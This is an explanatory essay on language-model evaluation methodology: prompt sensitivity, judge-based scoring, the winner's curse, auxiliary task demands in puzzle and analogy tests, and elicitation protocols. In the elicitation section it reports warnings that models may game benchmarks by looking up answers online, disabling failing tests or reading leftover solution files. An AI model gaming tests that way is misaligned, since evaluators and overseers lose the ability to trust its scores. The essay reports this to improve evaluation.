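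One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It scored the answers first by the usual automatic methods and then with a language model as judge, which checked whether each answer meant the same as the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual methods, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

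For multiple-choice questions, this comparison changed both the scorer and the output being scored. The automatic method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, while the judge read the model's written answer. As the previous section showed, these can differ for reasons unrelated to strict scoring. The open-ended benchmarks give a cleaner test, because the model writes an answer in both cases and only the scorer changes. On questions about stories, rankings became more consistent when the judge replaced word matching. On mathematics problems, they were equally consistent under both methods (a correlation of 0.96), because the automatic scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions. Both results support the view that a poor scorer can create sensitivity.

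An evaluator can separate the two explanations by saving the model's answers and scoring them again with a better method. Any spread that disappears came from the scoring, and the rest came from the model. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong also helps. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found in a pilot test that a program which took the last number in each response misread about 15% of the responses. For example, it recorded 40 instead of 160 for "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)".

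Hua and colleagues' data show that better scoring does not remove all sensitivity to the prompt. Three students graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma 2 got 48% of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. Random sampling cannot explain this, since the model always took its most probable token, and neither can rigid scoring, since people graded the answers. Average scores can stay stable across templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

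*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measured the effect of prompt templates in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the interaction between template and question. A single template was rarely best or worst on every question, so a tester cannot remove this variability by finding one good template.

### How sensitive are newer models?

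Rewording the prompt barely changed the scores of the strongest models tested in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which used the entrance exam for American law schools. Ku tried three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third asked for a single letter and nothing else. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on 1,037 questions. Statistical tests showed that any differences between prompts were smaller than two points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But a model that gets almost everything right has little room to vary, so these results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

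A newer model, GPT-5.4, did much worse on one legal task when the prompt included worked examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested the model on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, it answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions on that task, although "yes" was correct for only about half of them. Without the examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% of the questions right. Someone who ran only the standard prompt would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was guessing on this task.

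Damaging the prompt also affects some models more than others. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random alterations lowered accuracy by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and by 22.3% for one of Google's Gemini models. Some loss is reasonable if an alteration makes the question harder to understand, so these figures don't measure only sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

Advice about prompts may not carry over from one model to the next. Khan wrote a prompt that told the model it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with these rules and 93% with a simple request to think step by step. That is a difference of only four problems, so it could be luck. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 did worse with the rules (94.0%) than with the simple request (96.4%). *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*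 (2026) tested models on 50 calculations about a small electricity network. One change of format increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. These results support Harding and Sharadin's point that a shared prompt may handicap one of the models.

### One model, five formats

Suppose a tester runs one model on 200 questions in five formats and gets accuracies of 62%, 71%, 74%, 78% and 85%. The mean is

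(62 + 71 + 74 + 78 + 85) / 5 = 74

and the spread is 85 − 62 = 23 points. If all five formats had a true accuracy of 74%, luck would produce an average spread of at most about seven points, so the format very probably matters. The same five numbers support different claims:

| Figure | Claim it supports | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 74% | How well the model does in typical use | Users choose the five formats equally often |
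| Minimum, 62% | How badly it may do for an unlucky user | No common format is worse than these five |
| Maximum, 85% | What the model can do with a good prompt | The score is not inflated by luck, and the prompt does not give away answers |

The mean gives every format equal weight, but users often use some formats more than others. If 60% of users write their questions in the lowest-scoring format and 10% use each of the other four, the model's average score across users is 68%, not 74%.

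Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a figure that suits the purpose of the evaluation. A company that builds one fixed prompt into a product should look at the maximum, because its customers will never see the other prompts. A developer describing a new model should report the mean. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest a combined score for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. This score multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the mean, which here gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.76. It is convenient for ranking models but has no direct meaning, since it is neither the accuracy anyone gets nor an estimate of the model's ability.

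The highest score across the five formats comes closest to measuring the model's competence. It also matters most to a safety evaluator, because a determined user will keep trying prompts. But five formats are a small sample, and another format may produce a higher score.

### The best of many prompts

Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate performance, because every score contains some luck and the highest-scoring prompt was usually luckier than average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it arises because the researcher uses the same items to choose the prompt and to report its score.

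We can estimate the size of the bias for k prompts that are all equally good. If their true accuracy is p and each answers n questions, the best observed score will average about

p + c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where c depends on the number of prompts and is about 1.87 for 20 of them. With p = 0.70 and n = 100, the best of 20 prompts will score about 79%, though none of them is better than 70%. With 1,000 questions it will score about 73%. The formula treats each prompt's luck as independent. Prompts tested on the same questions share some of their luck, which makes the real bias smaller.

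Mizrahi and colleagues tested around 200 paraphrases on 100 questions each. If a model's true accuracy were 50% under every paraphrase, the formula puts the highest of those scores at about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues knew of this problem and advised developers to check a winning prompt on new questions.

Such a check uses held-out items, meaning questions that played no part in choosing the prompt. In the example with 20 prompts, the winning prompt would average its true accuracy of 70% on new questions. If the tester then tries more prompts and checks them on the same held-out items, the bias returns.

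*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the bias in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep the best version. The experiments used sets of 8 to 256 items to choose prompts and 600 other items to score them. The chosen rewrite's advantage was smaller on the 600 items than on the items used to choose it, by about as much as a statistical model of the noise predicted.

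*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a more elaborate correction called SIREN, which repeatedly splits the items and always scores the chosen prompt on the part not used to choose it. SIREN's average error stayed below a tenth of a percentage point. PromptEval, an existing method that estimates the scores of many prompts from partial results, gave estimates that were too low when it had few results and too high when it had many.

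A held-out score is a fair estimate of the model's performance with the chosen prompt, but it may understate the model's ability. The tester may have picked a mediocre prompt over a better one by chance, and the search may have missed better prompts altogether.

### Noise or a narrow ability?

When a score changes with the wording of a prompt, the evaluator needs to know how much it would have changed if the same prompt had simply been run again. When Ku shuffled the answer options for a small, seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158, so the result changed on 30% of the questions. For GPT-5, it changed on five questions out of 1,037. But when Ku asked the small model each question five times in the same words, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them, so much of the apparent effect of shuffling was probably ordinary variation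 between runs. The model's accuracy was about 57%, far above the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests a real but unreliable ability.

Even a model that always takes its most probable token can change its answer when the template changes. Suppose the correct option leads the next by 0.2 in log probability on one question and by 3 on another. A template that shifts the model's preference by 0.5 towards the wrong option will change its answer to the first question but not to the second. If the changes occur mainly on near-ties like the first, the model's knowledge of those questions is weak, and the wording only determines which of two almost equally probable options it picks.

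Other failures are systematic. GPT-5.4's long run of "yes" answers on the legal questions did not show that it lacked the ability to answer them, because removing the worked examples restored its accuracy without giving it any new information. The same model's results on Jiang and Zhai's longest lines of people are more likely to reflect a limit in its ability, because a large gap between equivalent wordings remained even with extended reasoning. Unless someone finds a neutral prompt that closes that gap, the best explanation is that the model's way of ordering people works better for some descriptions than for others. That would make the ability narrow, since anyone who needs to put people in order will encounter both kinds of description.

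If a model fails in every format, the wording is less likely to be the cause. On the electricity calculations, the older GPT-3.5 was off by more than 20% in at least 90% of cases, whichever format the testers used.

Evaluators should not treat a question as solved just because the model got it right under at least one template. With four answer options and 12 templates, a model that guessed at random each time would get about 97% of questions right at least once (1 − 0.75¹²). The best template's score is evidence of ability only if the template works across many questions, including new ones.

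Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, argue that sensitivity is part of a model's capability and that researchers should report it instead of averaging it away. They gave Qwen-plus, a model from Alibaba, 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had less variable ones, and the relationship accounted for 70% of the variance. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if ten versions get 90 and the eleventh gets 20, that one failure both lowers the average and raises the variability. Some versions also contained typing errors, vague wording or irrelevant stories, so some responses were worse because the request was worse. Reporting sensitivity is still sensible, because a user who writes only one prompt needs to know how much the response depends on its wording.

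People's judgments also depend on their instructions, but existing comparisons do not show that people are steadier than models. Cowart's study of sentence judgments found little effect, but it compared only two sets of instructions. Sclar and colleagues searched up to 320 formats, and a larger search will find a larger spread. A fair comparison would give people and models the same rewordings and measure how often each changes its answers, both when the wording changes and when it stays the same.

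## When a model fails, is the ability missing or the test at fault?

Rewording a prompt fixes some failures, such as GPT-5.4's long run of "yes" answers to legal questions. Others persist however a tester phrases the question, but even then the test may be at fault. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it.

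### Three ways to fail despite having an ability

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three auxiliary factors, meaning influences outside the ability itself that can make a competent model fail:

- Task demands. The test requires something besides the ability, as when Hu and Levy asked models which of two sentences was better instead of comparing the sentences' probabilities.
- Limits on computation. A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of work for each token, which theoretical results suggest is too little for many problems that take a series of steps. Written reasoning gives it more tokens to work with, just as pen and paper help a student who cannot do a sum mentally.
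- Interference between mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that a network trained on clock arithmetic can run several methods of addition at once. If one of them is only approximate, it may spoil the result of an exact one. Similarly, a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other get in the way.

Millière and Rathkopf count a task requirement as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An experiment can show whether the requirement lowers performance, but its independence depends on how researchers define the ability, and they often disagree about that.

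Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside a model is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They caution that researchers can sometimes identify a circuit that contributes little to what the network does.

They also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's successful method because people do not use it. A method should instead be judged by how widely it works. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that looks up memorized sums cannot, because it fails on new ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give an example from vision in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They showed that certain visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback mechanisms, although earlier work had suggested that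 they do.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", meaning that both should face equivalent constraints. Researchers can impose human limits on the machine or machine limits on people. For example, an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so people compared with it should choose from the same list instead of describing the picture freely. The eighty-sentence test by Dentella and colleagues was unfair in the opposite direction, since only the people had to choose between two fixed answers.

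### Why harder formats hurt small models more

Giving two models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Developmental psychologists have long argued that a demanding task can hide what a young child knows, and Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in four areas. For analogies and reflective reasoning, the more demanding test required the model to produce an answer instead of evaluating answers it was given. For word prediction and grammar, it required the model to answer a question about language, while the less demanding test measured the model's probabilities.

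Models scored lower on the demanding tests, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Hu and Frank explain that a score depends on both the model's knowledge and its ability to interpret and carry out the task with the resources it has. A small model has fewer resources for handling the task itself.

Some invented numbers show how this can distort a comparison. Suppose a small model can solve 70% of a set of problems and a large one 90%. A demanding answer format defeats the small model 40% of the time and the large one 5% of the time, regardless of whether it can solve the problem. Their scores are then

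- small model: 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%
- large model: 0.90 × 0.95 = 86%

The models differ by 20 percentage points in ability but by 44 in score, so someone who sees only the scores will greatly overestimate the larger model's lead.

Guessing could explain part of such a pattern. A model that knows nothing gets half the questions right when it chooses between two answers, and almost none when it has to write its own. Small models presumably guess more often, so they gain more from having answers to choose from. This explanation does not apply to the grammar tests, because a model that guesses gets 50% by either method.

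### Nested sentences: who had practised?

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested eight language models on subject-verb agreement in nested sentences. The models did almost perfectly when the inner subject and verb were close together, as in "The keys that the man holds are red." When three more words separated them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the models fell below chance on the inner verb. People had done better on these harder sentences, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grammar was brittle.

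Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the comparison was unequal because the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, whereas the models had no preparation. Lampinen put a few example sentences in the models' prompts, which was still less help than the people had received. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

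The four checks from the linguists' debate over nesting apply here: whether failure grows with load (Check 1), whether it shrinks with help that does not teach the ability (Check 2), whether an independent measurement identifies the limiting factor (Check 3), and whether different tasks give the same result (Check 4).

Lampinen's explanation does best on Check 2. A few examples removed the failure without changing the models' weights. The models are very unlikely to have learned English agreement from scratch from so few examples, and they had already shown that they could apply the rule when the inner subject and verb were close together.

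Check 1 is harder to satisfy. If the models had failed only because the task was unfamiliar, they should have done badly on the easy sentences too. Lack of preparation must therefore have mattered more when the sentence was hard. The examples may have led the models to expect several verbs in a row, which is rare in ordinary English. Frank and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why English readers overlook a missing verb.

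The scores below chance also need explaining, because random guessing would be right about half the time. A model that does worse must be consistently following a wrong cue, such as the number of the nearest noun. This looks like interference, and examples may have helped by strengthening the right cue. Check 3 would require measuring the strength of each cue separately and predicting which sentences a model will get wrong.

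For Check 4, GPT-5's near-perfect score on Amouyal and colleagues' double-nested sentences shows that at least one model can now handle such sentences, though the questions tested comprehension, not agreement. Its success doesn't show that older models had the ability, because its different training may have taught it something they never learned. Lampinen's evidence about the older models makes the test a better explanation for their failures than missing grammar.

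### Letter strings: is counting part of analogy?

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one change to a row of letters and has to make the same change to another row. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. They concluded that the ability had emerged without specific training.

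Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 on invented alphabets and with steps of two letters instead of one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a larger study in 2024 with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In an alphabet that begins m, q, a, t, z, for example, if "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z". People remained accurate on such problems, but the three models did much worse than with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's.

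In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered problems also require counting. To find the letter two places after "q" in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must locate "q" and count forward, and language models were known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it solved the problems about as well as people did. Without code, it did about as badly as the critics had found.

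Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take. This may take them little effort, though, because they can look back at the printed alphabet. If so, the same problem demands less of people than of models.

The code improved GPT-4's results, as Check 2 requires, but it may have done more than count. A program can replace each letter with its position, so that "m q a" becomes 1, 2, 3 and "m q t" becomes 1, 2, 4. This turns the problem into an analogy between ordinary numbers, which appear often in the model's training data. Lewis and Mitchell had changed the alphabet to test whether a model could manage without a familiar order, and numbering the letters provides one. A cleaner test would supply a tool that only returns the letter a given number of places after another, and leave the rest to the model.

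*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell's later paper, includes a measurement of the kind Check 3 requires. They gave the models an altered alphabet and asked only for the letter before or after a given one. The models were usually right, so they could apply "next" to the new order. This rules out the simplest version of the counting explanation, in which the models cannot find a letter's neighbour. They may still lose count over two steps, or when they must find several letters and work out the rule at once.

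Models released since then do much better, though unevenly. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet. Half of the problems involved letters one place apart and half two places apart.

| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 99.2% | 97.3% |
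| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart, and four of the five models scored higher. Long and colleagues do not say whether any of the models could run code, so their results do not settle the dispute about counting. But GPT-5.4's scores show that the best models can now handle an unfamiliar alphabet.

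The table also allows a rough version of Check 1. If counting is the obstacle, a step of two places should be harder than a step of one. It was harder for every model, and GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy, but Qwen3.8-27B lost less than two points. With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the problems that required finding and replacing a wrong letter in a sequence, but about 75% of the other five types. All six types used the same alphabet, so trouble with counting does not easily explain the low score on one type. Finding a wrong letter means working out what the sequence should have been, which is closer to the reasoning the test is supposed to measure.

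Counting is therefore a good explanation for some of the failures but a poor one for others. It remains a plausible explanation for GPT-4's failures until someone tries a tool that only counts.

### Puzzles: too hard, too long or impossible?

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They chose four puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

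Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. All of them did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method and the models only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

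Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test, and one of the objections was beyond dispute. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and their agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original study used a boat of that size with six or more pairs, so it marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

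Lawsen also argued that long answers had run into the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, while the models had at most 64,000. Some outputs stopped partway, with a note that this was "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials.

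The output limit cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded in a revised version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that models may stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues replied in their own revision that the models' first wrong moves come too early for that explanation. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping there would leave the solution unfinished, but it would not explain an illegal move.

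In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the same explanation in the way Check 2 calls for, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

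River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Even the 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, over and over, until everyone is across after 197 trips. The model struggled most with puzzles that had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves solve them. The number of people is therefore a bad measure of load for Check 1.

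In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The failure was real, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model of the time, had little trouble with the same puzzle.

### Small errors in long solutions

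An accumulation of small errors might explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi if output limits and impossible puzzles do not. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a solution of L moves with probability pᴸ. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with p = 0.999 the model would succeed 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model stops reasoning at some size.

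*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and labelled the disks in random order so the models could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, as their mathematical model of accumulating errors predicted. They concluded that small random errors, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse.

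A constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. A model that made one error in every 40 moves, as the eight-disk failures suggest, would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. The chance of an error on each move must therefore depend on the puzzle's size as well as the number of moves. Random sampling alone cannot explain the errors, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always took its most probable token.

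The checks best support the explanation that the models had learned the method but could not carry it out reliably. This explains why they failed more often as solutions got longer, as Check 1 requires. It also explains why they could easily produce a working program and why giving them the method made no difference. The program is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have memorized the code.

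The design of *LEAD* (2026) could supply the independent measurement for Check 3. The prompt includes the best strategy, and the model must write down its move and the resulting position, so the researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes one move. An evaluator could measure the error rate on these single moves and test whether it predicts where long solutions fail.

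Later models get further, but not on every puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, both from late 2025, stayed reliable on River Crossing at every level. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed by the fourth level. Yet GPT-5 Pro, which collapsed there, was by far the best model on a set of logic problems, which it solved up to the sixth level. A general inability to reason would not produce this pattern, so under Check 4, this suggests a difficulty specific to the Tower of Hanoi. The scoring may explain part of that difficulty, since Utsho and colleagues count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete or their program cannot read it.

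### When a demand is part of the ability

Lawsen and Shojaee's team at Apple could agree that the models knew the method but made mistakes in applying it, and still disagree about whether the models could solve the puzzle. Lawsen regards writing out thousands of moves as "typing", unrelated to reasoning, while Shojaee's team regards following a procedure accurately as part of reasoning. They compare a model that writes a program to a student who complains about doing integration by hand when software gives the answer at once. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

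To decide such cases without relying on what seems trivial to people, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its success. On this criterion, keeping track of the disks is not an auxiliary demand. A model that solves five disks by writing out the moves succeeds because it tracks where each disk is after every move. If it loses track with eight disks, the process that produced its success has broken down. The output limit is an auxiliary demand because it plays no part in solving five disks.

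The criterion partly supports both sides when applied to letter strings. A model can solve "a b c" in the ordinary alphabet without counting because it has seen that order many times, so counting is a new requirement in the scrambled alphabet, as Webb and colleagues say. But this also means that the model's original success depended on a familiar order, as Lewis and Mitchell suspected. Anyone who calls counting auxiliary has to accept a narrower description of what the first test measured.

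The defence becomes an excuse when a researcher defines the ability after seeing the failure. Almost any task consists of steps, so a defender can always say that the model has the ability apart from the step it got wrong. For example, they could say that a model that fails at long division can divide but can't subtract, and that one that fails at subtraction can subtract but can't borrow. To prevent this, researchers can state beforehand which steps belong to the ability and which changes to the test should not affect the result. They should also apply the same definition when the model succeeds. If they treat writing out moves as typing rather than reasoning when the model fails, they can't count a correct list of 31 moves as evidence of reasoning.

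Evaluators who compare models with people still need to define the ability they are testing. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM on the Apple study, acknowledges that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But it argues that people invented computers to handle large, tedious problems like this one, and that Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with an AI program in 1957. Errors that people also make are weak evidence that models don't reason as people do, but they matter just as much as any other errors when someone needs to trust a model to carry out a long procedure without mistakes.

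Whether a failure shows a missing ability or a faulty test thus depends on what the result is for. A programmer who wants code that solves the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need the model to list every move, so it is enough to test the code. But if a company wants a model to operate equipment through hundreds of dependent steps, without a program to do it, the test must measure how accurately the model carries out those steps.

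## How much more can a model do when evaluators try harder?

Even when a test is fair and measures the right ability, the score depends partly on the evaluator's effort. A better prompt, a larger token budget, a code interpreter or several attempts will often raise the score without changing the model's weights. Evaluators call these efforts elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation.

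A model can do much more when evaluators try harder. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a result from Pimpale and colleagues, who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects. The model solved 33% of the tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

### Why a score is a lower bound

When a model completes a task, we know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, though only for tasks like the ones in the test.

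The same reasoning applies to scores. Let C be all the conditions that fit within some stated limits, such as a budget of one million tokens, and let s(c) be the model's true accuracy under conditions c. The most the model can do within those limits is the highest value of s(c) anywhere in C. An evaluator tries only a few of these conditions, T, and the best of a few can't exceed the best of all:

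max s(c) over T ≤ max s(c) over C

Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 58% with the best set-up anyone has found. The elicitation gap is then at least 18 percentage points. If someone later finds a set-up that reaches 66%, the gap was at least 26 points all along.

The inequality holds for true accuracy, but a measured score can exceed true accuracy. Luck inflates the best of many scores, such as the score from the best of many prompts. The model may also get its answers without using the ability being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that models may search for benchmark answers online, disable tests that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. More tools and tokens give a model more chances to do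 these things, so evaluators who try harder also have to check the transcripts more carefully.

Researchers began to compare elicitation methods systematically in 2023, when Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed "post-training enhancements", including prompting methods, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. To put them on one scale, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, though these estimates are for models that are now long out of date.

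### The UK protocol

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a summary of its methods in July 2025 as AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It described existing practice as inconsistent, with methods that often failed to transfer from one model or task to another. The International Network's guide, which refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail, adds figures for dividing up the questions. Together they describe a procedure like this:

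1. The evaluator chooses a baseline to compare against, decides how to analyse the results, and runs a small pilot.
2. The evaluator divides the questions into three sets with no overlap. Two to five questions are for exploring by hand, 70–80% are for tuning, and 20–30% are for the final evaluation.
3. Using the exploratory and tuning questions, the evaluator looks for glaring failures and fixes them. The model may be misreading the instructions, refusing to answer or using a tool wrongly.
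4. The evaluator tries better prompts, tools and scaffolds on the tuning questions, and records what each change was for and what it did to the score.
5. The evaluator settles on one configuration and runs it on the evaluation questions, which nobody has looked at during tuning.
6. The evaluator reports the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

The fifth step separates real gains from overfitting, or fitting the set-up to quirks of particular questions. Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions and uses 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. The baseline scores 50% on both the tuning and evaluation questions. After two weeks of work, the new configuration scores 66% on the tuning questions and 58% on the evaluation questions. The best estimate of the real gain is therefore 8 points, and the other 8 points of the gain on the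 tuning questions came from overfitting or luck.

A gain of 8 points on 50 questions is only four more right answers. If the two configurations' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Running both configurations on the same questions several times would help show whether it is real, as would a larger evaluation set. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with 5,000 questions doesn't need to use 70% of them for tuning.

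A held-out set also can't reveal every false gain. If the answers to all 200 questions are on the internet, a model with a browser can look up answers to the evaluation questions as easily as to the tuning questions, and the gain will look real.

### More tokens

A token budget is one of the simplest conditions to change. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce answers rather than to learn. The team, most of whom work at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks.

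Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the text grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was correct (or gave a partial score, on the medical benchmark). In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

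| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
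| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens may still matter for software despite the small gains on the two software benchmarks, because evaluators already use large budgets there and McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the usual range. On HealthBench, by contrast, the score barely changed even though the budget grew 625-fold.

The study also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. On 71 challenges in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, probably because it had already completed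 most of the steps.

Newer models tended to use large budgets better. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later ones generally continued. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

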